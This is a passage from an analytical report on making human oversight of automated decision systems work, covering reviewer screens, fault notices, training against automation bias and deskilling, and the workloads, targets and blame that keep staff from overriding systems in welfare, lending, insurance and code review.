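In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (October 2026), Faas, Dargasz and colleagues wrote that research on AI explanations has had mixed success in improving how people and AI perform together. In their own study, they tested other changes to the reviewer's screen.

Researchers followed eight tutors on a university statistics course over a three-month lecture period. The course had an AI learning assistant that discussed exercises with 159 students. Each tutor had to review anonymised logs of at least five conversations a week, identify undesirable behaviour by the assistant and write feedback on it. One researcher observed twelve weekly meetings, and the team ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

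In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could now filter the conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, send a message to a student and read comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to rewrite the assistant's instructions so it would keep explanations short and give away less in its hints.

The tutors most valued the filter for picking more interesting conversations and the page for sharing them. In the questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastering the task after the changes. But they were still unsure whether their feedback made any difference. The researchers conclude that better screens could not solve this, because the feedback had changed the assistant only once. Reviewers need to know what happened to their corrections, and the organisation has to act on those corrections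 before a screen can show the result.

Another problem was that nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Tutors gave inconsistent feedback, and one noticed that they had treated the same thing as a problem in one chat and as the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues call this "a normative gap, not an informational one". They argue that somebody, such as the teaching team or the assistant's provider, must set a standard and take responsibility for it. Likewise, if no rule stated how to treat overtime, the benefits clerk could see every payslip and every step of the calculation and still not know whether the refusal was wrong.

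Several tutors enjoyed learning from how the assistant answered questions. Faas and colleagues are cautious about building on this, because a reviewer who learns her standards from a system is less able to judge it independently.

The study is exploratory because it involved eight tutors who used the new screens for only about three weeks. It recorded the tutors' experience of the work but did not measure how many errors they caught, so a feature they liked may not have made them better reviewers.

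Still, the sharing page seems worth trying elsewhere. The tutors had been exchanging anonymised conversations through private channels before it existed, and one said that it improved their understanding of the system. With something similar, a subpostmaster could have asked other branches whether they had the same shortfall, instead of relying on the helpline's answer.

### What to give reviewers

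Access to the source records is the most important measure. A reviewer should be able to open the payslip, interview transcript or transaction log from the screen that shows the output. The call workers discussed in a later section could do this. The screen should also show which figures the software took from those records and mark anything that is missing.

Staff also need a one-page account of the system's limits and known faults. It should cover what the system is for, which cases it handles badly, how often it is wrong and how the organisation worked that out. If the supplier will not disclose error rates, the organisation should note this on the page and can then check a random sample of decisions itself.

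The page will soon be out of date unless staff also receive notices of changes. Staff should get each notice before the change takes effect, and it should explain what will look different. It should also give the exact date, so that a clerk who sees a run of odd refusals can check whether they began with the update.

Staff need a named contact who can find out whether other people have reported the same problem. A helpline can do this too, but only if its advisers have the current list of faults and can see reports from other offices. It is useful for staff to hear that nobody else has reported a problem, but misleading if the adviser has not checked.

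A fault notice for the housing software might look like this. All the details are invented.

> **Fault notice 14: overtime counted as regular pay.** We sent this notice at 10:30 on 9 March and will update it by noon on 12 March. Since the update on 2 March, the software has sometimes treated a month with overtime as the applicant's normal pay, so it may refuse people whose usual income is below the limit. Check all refusals since then that give the reason "income over limit" by comparing the income figure on the decision screen with the payslips. Suspect the fault if the figure matches one month with overtime and the other months are lower. If so, hold the refusal letter and work out the applicant's income under section 4 of the housing rules. If it is below the limit, override the refusal and enter code F14. You do not need to write a justification. If you cannot override the decision, send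 the case to the contact below. We have stopped the nightly recalculation for cases with code F14, so your change should remain in place. Tell us if it does not. The income rules team is reopening cases where the letter has already been sent. You do not need to search for these, but if an applicant calls, tell them that we are checking the decision. We do not yet know whether bonuses and holiday pay cause the same error, so please report any examples. The contact is Anna Reid in the income rules team, on extension 4417. If she is away, call Tom Ellis on 4420.

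The organisation should send the notice as soon as it has good reason to suspect a fault, even if nobody has found the cause, because the software will keep refusing claims in the meantime. The notice also needs its section on what is still unknown. Without it, a clerk who has just read a warning about overtime may check only for overtime and miss the same mistake with a bonus.

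## Training, practice and the loss of skill

When a fault notice appears, a clerk has to work out the applicant's income herself. If the software has done this for three years, she may be out of practice, or she may never have done it if she only joined last spring.

A reviewer needs to know how to operate the software, how to judge its outputs and how to make the decision without it. Training to operate the housing software covers which fields to fill in and which button sends the letter. Training to judge its outputs covers the mistakes it makes, what they look like on the screen and which document would reveal them. Reviewers learn to decide claims without the software through practice, and they keep that skill only if they continue to decide claims themselves.

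An employer has little choice but to provide the operating course, because nobody could start work without it. Practice in judging outputs and deciding claims is easier to leave out, because the office can run without it, at least for a while. EDPS sets a higher standard by defining an operator as someone who has been properly trained to supervise the system and has enough authority to override it.

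Staff who can only operate the software will pass on its errors, because a wrong refusal does not set off a warning message. The letter prints as usual, and as far as the clerk can tell everything has worked. The German loan consultants could enter the data and click "make a decision" correctly and still give a customer the wrong answer. An employer might buy a general course on AI to meet a legal duty on AI literacy, but it won't help the clerk much if it never mentions overtime.

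Police in the Basque Country use a tool called EPV-R to score the risk of serious violence against a partner, but its users reportedly lacked the training to interpret the scores. An officer can complete such an assessment correctly without knowing how often people with low scores go on to commit serious violence, or what to do when the victim's account is more alarming than the score. An officer who doesn't know these things has little basis for disagreeing with the score.

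### Warnings and practice with errors

The simplest way to prepare staff for a system's errors is to warn them. *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) tested two kinds of warning. Its 93 participants imagined that they were personnel managers and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. Ninety per cent were full-time students, mostly of psychology, and only ten had any experience of personnel work.

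The researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover these errors only by clicking past the overview to the applicants' details.

All participants first read a short description of the dashboard, and a control group read nothing else. An error-warning group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all relevant information before deciding. A responsibility group read that data protection law required them to check the dashboard's assessment, and that they were responsible for the selection and would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

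The error warning led to somewhat more checking. For the first job, participants who had read the warning opened about 15 pages of detailed information on average, compared with 8 in the control group. For the second job, they spent longer on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. Most other measures of checking showed no statistically significant difference. The responsibility notice made people feel more responsible but had no significant effect on how much they checked.

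Neither text improved the choices. The error-warning group picked an average of 4.39 of the five suitable applicants for each job, and the control group picked 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second. But the error-warning group rated its own decisions more highly. An employer who relies on a warning could make staff more confident without making them more accurate.

The paper's abstract recommends telling people about errors to improve their decisions, which is more than these results support. Participants who checked more did choose better, but careful people may be more likely both to check and to choose well. However, the average was already above four out of five, which left little room for improvement, and the study was too small to rule out a slight benefit.

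People seem to learn more from experiencing an error than from reading about one. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) taught 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students first learned to find and repair faults by hand, then practised with the aid. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

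During practice, the aid worked perfectly for half the students. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they found out. In the test that followed, the aid detected nine faults and then missed one. Eighty per cent of the students who had only heard about failures overlooked the missed fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures.

When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students had apparently learned from a single failure what they had not learned from the warning. In a benefits office, that first failure could leave someone without money for rent.

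However, experiencing missed alarms made almost no difference to whether students followed a wrong diagnosis. When the aid gave one at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, and a fifth of those had looked up everything they needed to prove it wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006), in which the aid gave false diagnoses during practice. Students who had experienced these checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing.

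Practice cases should cover every kind of error that matters in the job. A clerk who has practised only on wrong refusals may go on signing wrong approvals. She may also be unprepared for an unusual claim that the software fails to flag.

A few errors may be enough to change how people behave. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that failures of the aid affected participants' later behaviour more strongly than good experiences with it. It is less clear how long the effect lasts, because the students in the spacecraft study were tested on the same day they practised, while a clerk may go months without seeing an error.

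Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. The spacecraft results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because practice with missed alarms greatly reduced the number of students who overlooked the next one, but some still did. An organisation can reasonably expect such practice to reduce errors, but it will need other checks for the errors that remain.

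The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when people first encounter a system's failure on the job. Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS, the flight-control function that pushed the nose down, or train them to deal with it. After the first crash, in October 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin describing the symptoms and the procedure to follow. The pilots in the second crash, in March 2019, began that procedure by cutting the electrical power to the stabiliser. They could not then move the stabiliser enough by hand, so they restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The US regulator later required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the aircraft again.

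It is uncertain whether simulator training would have saved either flight, because a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly. MCAS needed correcting, and pilots needed to be better prepared. An employer that knows of a dangerous fault should likewise not treat training as a substitute for fixing it.

### How a skill fades

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a system takes over the task. For example, a benefits clerk might stop working out applicants' incomes because the software now does it. After some months, she may no longer remember how the rules treat a bonus or holiday pay, and looking it up takes longer than accepting the figure on the screen.

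The claims handler accepts the software's figure more and more often. Because she sees it before she has worked out her own, she never learns that her own would have been wrong. Her manager sees only that she rarely disagrees with the software, takes this as a sign that the software is good, and gives her more files to check. Then the software breaks down for a week and she has to decide claims by hand, the situation Bainbridge warned about in 1983.

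In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants had problems returning to manual work after using the most highly automated aid.

A reviewer can also perform worse without forgetting anything. If she is used to the software catching problems, she may look less carefully, even when it is off. Practice should help a clerk who has forgotten the rule on holiday pay, but a clerk who knows the rule and has stopped looking for errors may need fewer files or a better reason to look.

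### The colonoscopy studies

The most direct evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The adenoma detection rate is the proportion of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In late 2021, the centres introduced AI software that marks suspected polyps on the screen. The software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months or so before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after it.

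These doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience, so they are very unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they came to rely on the software and became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without it. If so, the doctors lost some of their attention rather than their skill, and "deskilling" is a slightly misleading term.

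It is also uncertain whether the AI caused the fall, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, who saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

A heavier workload is one possible reason for the lower rate. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382, including those with AI, in the second. The patients also changed somewhat. Budzyń and colleagues still found a lower rate after adjusting for age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had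 the largest falls, which one would expect if those rates had been partly luck.

With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was no better than the 28.4% they had found before the software was introduced, although earlier trials had suggested that it would raise the rate. Perhaps the doctors had become so much less attentive that the software could not make up for it, or perhaps something else about those months, such as the patients or the workload, lowered the rate with and without AI. The study does not establish which explanation is right. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

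A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline in how often doctors detected a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
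| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors showed a statistically significant improvement with AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well in the final phase as they had at the start.

This doesn't refute the Polish study, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors no longer have the software. Their trial has its own weaknesses. The less experienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them examined very few patients in that phase.

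The choice of measure also matters. In a three-year Japanese study, doctors' adenoma detection without AI continued to improve. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that the rate of invasive cancers found in examinations without AI was more than double the rate with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing attention to trivial ones. This is one interpretation of one study, but something similar could happen in other jobs. A clerk could become very good at spotting overtime errors and still miss a rarer mistake that leaves a family homeless, so a test of her skill should count serious errors separately.

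So far, the evidence that AI erodes professional skill is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. That is probably enough to justify a simple precaution, such as having staff handle a few cases a week without AI. But employers cannot use it to predict how much skill staff will lose, or how quickly.

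### Recruits who have never decided a case alone

Studies of experienced doctors provide little evidence about recruits who start after the software is introduced, because those recruits have no skill to lose. Even the less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. Their results are still a warning, because these doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but the trial did not show that they learned to find more without it.

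A benefits office may not notice at first that its recruits cannot decide a claim, because they take unusual cases to older colleagues who still know how to calculate an income by hand. When those colleagues leave, the office loses the people who are most likely to notice a strange result and who could write practice cases and mark the answers.

New staff then learn from the software what a normal decision looks like. If it was already refusing people with overtime when the new staff joined, those refusals will look normal to them. Old files will not correct this impression, because they contain the software's decisions, including the wrong ones. Some of the newcomers at the German bank, who had no background in lending, were probably in a similar position.

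While experienced staff are still there, the office should have them decide a set of past claims from the documents alone and write down their reasons. After they leave, the office can use these claims as cases with known answers. Experience does not guarantee good judgement, so two people should decide each claim separately and then discuss any disagreement.

### A training plan for a benefits clerk

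This plan is for a clerk who reviews the housing software's decisions. The quantities are suggestions that an office should adjust to its own work.

| Part | What the clerk does | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding by hand | Decides 30 past claims from the documents, without seeing the software's results, and compares her answers with those of two experienced clerks | Reasoning only; the studies above did not test this |
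| Operating the software | Learns to open the source records, override a decision and escalate a fault, using a training copy | She needs this to do the job, but it does not teach her to spot errors |
| Known faults | Reads the page on the system's limits and the current fault notices, and finds an example of each fault in old files | Weak: in the experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, a general warning increased checking but did not improve choices |
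| Practice cases with known errors | Reviews 40 cases, ten of them wrong, and learns the right answer after each | Moderate: small laboratory experiments with students, including the one by Bahner and colleagues |
| Pass standard | Reviews 40 new cases, catches at least nine of the ten errors and wrongly changes no more than two of the 30 correct decisions | Judgement; no experiment supports these particular numbers |
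| Unaided practice | Decides five current claims a week before the software shows its result | Mixed: the colonoscopy studies disagree about skill loss, and they did not test practice as a remedy |
| Retraining | Repeats the relevant part after one of the events below | Judgement |

The ten wrong cases should include wrong refusals, wrong approvals and claims that the software should have flagged. For each one, the clerk should name the document that shows the error and then correct the decision in the training copy, so that she learns what to do after noticing an error. Some of the correct decisions should look odd at first, because otherwise she may learn to override anything unusual.

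A test with ten errors is a rough measure. A clerk who catches 80% of errors in the long run would still find at least nine of the ten more than a third of the time, and one who catches 95% would find fewer than nine about one time in eleven. The office should therefore look at which errors a clerk missed as well as how many, and anyone who fails should practise on those before trying again with new cases. The office can also combine the result with the clerk's weekly unaided decisions, which soon add up to a larger sample.

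When the clerk's unaided decision differs from the software's, somebody should find out which was right, because the disagreement may reveal a gap in her knowledge or a new fault in the software. The five claims she decides on her own take longer than ordinary reviews, so her manager has to reduce her other work or she will rush them.

The clerk should retrain when the housing rules change, when an update changes how the software decides, or when the office discovers a new kind of fault. She should also retrain after more than three months away, if her unaided decisions become noticeably less accurate, or if she misses a seeded error (a known wrong output the office has placed among her cases). The retraining can be short, and after an update, ten cases that show the new behaviour may be enough. If several clerks miss the same error, the office should check the screen and the fault notice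 before retraining anyone.

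## Authority to override, and the time and targets that limit it

Suppose the benefits clerk has finished her training, read the fault notice and found the month of overtime that led to a refusal. She still has to change the decision. Her formal authority is the permission that a rule or job description gives her, while her practical authority is what she can do given the software, her workload, her targets and the likely reaction of her managers.

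Some employees can change a result without having the formal authority to do so. The German loan consultants, for example, could sometimes do this by entering two years of residence instead of one. A reviewer can also have formal authority to change a result but be unable to use it in practice. An organisation may easily overlook this problem because usually only the permission is written down, not the obstacles to using it.

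### How a right to override becomes unusable

The software may have no override function. A policy may allow clerks to correct decisions while the screen offers only "confirm" and "back". A clerk discovers this only when she tries to change a decision, so the policy can be in force for months before anyone finds out that clerks can't follow it.

Other systems let staff override a decision only with a manager's approval. This can be sensible when the payment is large or the manager knows more about the subject. It works badly if the manager has not read the file and staff need approval only when they disagree with the system, because it is then easier for a clerk to let an error through than to interrupt someone to correct it. If the manager deals with requests twice a week but letters go out every evening, the refusal will reach the applicant before the manager considers the correction.

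Requiring written reasons only for overrides has a similar effect. Suppose the clerk has four hours for 60 refusals, or four minutes each. Confirming a refusal takes one click, but overriding it takes 12 minutes of writing, which is the time allotted for three other files. Six overrides leave her less than three minutes to review each file, so she is more likely to miss the next error. She may well start saving her overrides for the worst cases.

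Targets can make some errors impossible to correct without a penalty. If the office expects clerks to agree with the software 97% of the time, a clerk can override at most 30 of every 1,000 decisions. If the software gets 50 of them wrong, she has to leave at least 20 errors uncorrected to meet the target, even if she spots every one. A target for the number of files closed per day also encourages her to agree with the software, because agreeing is quicker than overriding.

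Fear of blame can also discourage staff from overriding the software. Suppose the clerk is 80% sure that a refusal of housing support is wrong. If she overrides it, there is a 20% chance that she has made a mistake she can be blamed for. Confirming it carries an 80% chance that someone wrongly goes without support, but that mistake will look like the software's, so a clerk who considers only her own position will confirm the refusal.

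### Profiling job seekers in Poland

Several of these obstacles affected the Polish job centres mentioned in the first section. In 2014 the labour ministry gave these almost 350 centres a system for deciding how much help each unemployed person could get. It scored the answers to 24 questions by fixed rules. The software took eight answers, such as age, sex and education, from existing records. A counsellor interviewed the job seeker and chose the other 16 from set lists. The software then added up the scores and proposed one of three profiles. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives the approximate share of people in each.

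- Profile I, with 2% to 5% of the unemployed, was for people who seemed likely to find work quickly. They needed little attention but could still get training vouchers or money to start a business.
- Profile II, with about two thirds, was for people who lacked some skills or education but seemed promising. They could apply for the widest range of help.
- Profile III, with around 30%, was for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness, disability or addiction. They could not use the regular programmes, and job centres rarely ran the special ones meant for them.

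A job seeker wrongly assigned Profile III could therefore lose almost all the help on offer. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that job seekers had no right of appeal. The ministry also advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its answer options so that people could not game the score. One man told the researchers he did not know his profile or what the profiles were. In practice, the counsellor was often the only person who could notice and correct a mistake.

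Counsellors had the formal authority to override the proposed profile, because the software let them replace it with another. By an early official count, 49.3% of counsellors had done this at least once, but only 0.58% of all profiles had been changed. Later figures for the share of profiles changed were higher but stayed below 4%.

The low override rate is unlikely to mean that the profiles were nearly always right, because the ministry had not based the scoring on any estimate of people's chances of finding work. It adjusted the formula until about 60% of job seekers fell into Profile II and 20% into each of the others. It later changed the intended split to 70% in Profile II and 15% in each of the others. It expected this change to affect the classification of more than 10% of the unemployed, far more people than all the counsellors' overrides affected.

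AlgorithmWatch reports that in a government evaluation, 44% of the job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change.

The software let counsellors accept a profile without comment but required them to type a justification for changing one. Writing the justification took time, and the ministry could inspect it. A message highlighted in green read "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give the justification requirement as one reason counsellors were reluctant to override profiles.

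Workload was another constraint. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. The average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took no more than four minutes. A counsellor working at that speed might not have asked every question, let alone considered whether the profile suited the person.

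The ministry's handbook told counsellors they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and answers. This guidance was meant to catch people who gave false answers to get more support. It did not help counsellors who believed an honest person had received the wrong profile.

According to EDPS, some local managers banned or discouraged overrides that the ministry allowed. The job centres belonged to local government and did not report directly to the ministry, which left room for practice to differ between areas. AlgorithmWatch reports that the computer made the final decision in many areas but was only one part of a broader assessment in others. It also found that staff feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned an override.

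Counsellors still influenced the results, mostly covertly. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so for homeless clients one counsellor chose "too much competition" when she thought the main problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-search skills and self-presentation" when she thought it was hygiene. Another approach was to ensure that a homeless person was placed in Profile III whatever the score. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, conclude that staff who were critical of the algorithm often worked around it without openly correcting it.

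The 0.58% figure therefore understates how much the counsellors decided. But their workarounds left no record of disagreement that could have shown the ministry its list was incomplete. Job seekers who never saw the answers also could not object to them.

The contribution of each obstacle cannot be determined, because every office had the same software and the same warning, and there was no comparison group of counsellors who could override freely. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, groups the influences into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on a system. The Polish evidence supports paying more attention to working conditions, but it does not rule out that some counsellors simply trusted the score.

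Poland's government abolished the system in 2019 for a reason largely unrelated to overrides. The Constitutional Tribunal had ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified which personal data the profiling could use.

### A manual route in German consumer credit

Some German lenders officially allow staff to override the system. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied decisions on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. They held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders.

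The software in these banks applies fixed rules and shows the result as a traffic light. Green means front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation. The case then goes to a risk analyst, who considers additional criteria and can decide largely independently of the software.

Front-desk staff have much less power. According to HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), when the data are clear, they have no authority to decide, but they can ask for manual processing if a case does not fit the form. One adviser remembered a couple on parental leave who wanted a mortgage. He would not have thought it possible, but a colleague found their situation understandable and told him to process the application by hand.

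Another adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the payment would easily cover the gap, but the software treated him as having no income.

The loan consultants described earlier could see that a case was unusual but had nowhere to send it. The advisers in the HIIG study could reach someone with permission to overrule the software, so they did not need that permission themselves. An employer can give staff access to such a person without letting every front-desk worker approve loans.

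The yellow light does not help when the system wrongly shows red. The customer then depends on an adviser who notices the error and knows about manual processing. The couple on parental leave had an adviser who had apparently learned from a colleague that manual processing could be used for a mortgage like theirs. A new employee with less helpful colleagues might have turned them away.

Züger and colleagues also found that employees' willingness to depart from a recommendation depends on the bank's incentives and its attitude to mistakes. An employee whose bonus depends on the accuracy of forecasts may be more cautious than one whose bonus depends on the total amount lent. Staff who fear serious consequences for one wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation.

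The interviews do not show how often staff used the manual route or whether the resulting loans were sound. Discretion could also hurt customers. One adviser complained that colleagues in the credit department had turned down a business because another company in the same industry had once defaulted.

### Disputed targets and review times at two American insurers

In two disputes in the United States, patients say that the medical staff who formally made or approved decisions about insurance coverage had little real choice. The company in each dispute rejects that description.

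The first involves naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group that managed patients' care after they left hospital. Its nH Predict tool estimated how long a patient would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The STAT article *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (Casey Ross and Bob Herman, 2023) reported that managers gave employees a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours.

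Patients' families sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used the tool in place of doctors' judgement and disciplined employees who departed from its predictions. UnitedHealth answered that nH Predict is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and that it does not make coverage decisions. The company said those decisions follow the terms of the patient's plan and the rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

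Both accounts could be partly true. A doctor may sign every denial while the employees who prepare the files are under pressure to match a prediction. If the reported target existed, an employee who believed a patient needed another week had a personal reason not to recommend it, regardless of who made the final decision.

The complaint also claimed an error rate of more than 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. That share does not measure the tool's overall error rate, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest.

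In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims but allowed two to continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The contract claim relies on plan documents that said clinical staff and physicians would make the coverage decisions.

The second dispute is about time for review. The insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to check whether the treatment on a claim matched a diagnosis for which the company considered it appropriate. If it did not, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, in the ProPublica article *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), reported that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds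 to submit 50 denials.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple code-matching tool that speeds up payment for routine procedures and said the tool does not use artificial intelligence. The reviews can leave a patient to pay the bill, but Cigna said they take place after treatment and so do not stop anyone from receiving care.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A doctor who signs at the reported speed may have full permission to approve a claim, but she doesn't have time to open the file and find out whether she should. If these claims require only matching the codes, as Cigna's account suggests, her signature adds nothing to that check.

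Policyholders sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. Neither this ruling nor the one in Minnesota decided whether the allegations were true.

### More code than reviewers can read

Software engineers usually have clear authority to reject a colleague's work. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can examine before the company merges it into the main code. A reviewer can approve it, comment on it or ask for a different solution. An increase in the number of pull requests can reduce this power, even if nobody takes it away.

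*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company reached the target after ten months, when AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

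The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company filled part of the gap with AI code review tools. The table shows the share of pull requests that received each kind of review.

| | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
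| A review with a written comment by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Most of the fall in human review was in reviews with comments. The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment. Those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the pattern suggests that the time for discussing changes had not grown with the work. For nearly a third of pull requests, no person had the chance to object.

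The choice of target may have added to the pressure. Because the company counted merged pull requests, a reviewer who blocked a change lowered a colleague's count. He et al. did not test this effect, and they found little change in output at the time of the announcement.

This loss of human review does not seem to have let many more bad changes through. If it had, developers should have had to undo more of them, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Reviewers may have turned down more changes, or developers may have abandoned more.

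These results count against the claim that review had collapsed. Much of the earlier human review may not have been catching serious errors, the AI reviewers may have caught enough of them, or the damage may not have appeared yet. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain, and that developers may have used AI for safer changes. They reasonably interpret the evidence as ruling out only a sudden drop in quality.

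The company is also unusual in placing no limits on spending for AI tools and wanting staff to experiment, so its gains may be larger than those elsewhere. Reviewers elsewhere are also under pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects, where outsiders can propose changes, and found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Changes from contributors with little responsibility for the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

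Developers can often reverse a wrong line of code the next day, and users will complain if the program stops working. A company can therefore reduce its review of routine code more confidently than a benefits office can reduce its review of refusals, which may be wrong without anyone noticing.

### The moral crumple zone

When a decision turns out to be wrong, an organisation may still point out that an employee could have changed it. In "Moral Crumple Zones: Cautionary Tales in Human-Robot Interaction" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this employee's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the employee absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

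One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, which made the accident worse. Calling this human error was accurate but left out the people who had designed the misleading light.

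The idea helps explain why a formal right to override can leave an employee worse off. If the benefits clerk had no override button, her manager could hardly blame her for a wrong refusal. Once she has one, the refusal looks like her choice, even if she had only 40 seconds for the file and had been warned about her override rate. An employer can add the button quickly, but has to keep paying for the time and support she needs to use it.

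Some organisations may want this result. Züger and colleagues refer to earlier work on companies that put a person into an automated process specifically to make that person liable. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people often cannot provide the oversight that policies expect of them, and that such policies can give agencies and suppliers a way to avoid responsibility. The same result can occur without anyone planning it, because a manager who investigates a complaint finds the clerk's name on the file and would have to look much harder to find the person who set her workload.

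Elish's argument rests on a few well-known accidents, so it does not establish how often this happens. Employees can also be at fault, as when a clerk has the payslips open, enough time and a working override, but confirms the refusal because she dislikes the applicant. Before holding a reviewer responsible, an investigator should find out what she could see, how long she had and what had happened to colleagues who disagreed with the system.

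### Making the right to override usable

The measures below are based on the obstacles in these cases. None of the studies tested them against a comparison group, so an office that adopts them should check whether its staff correct more errors afterwards.

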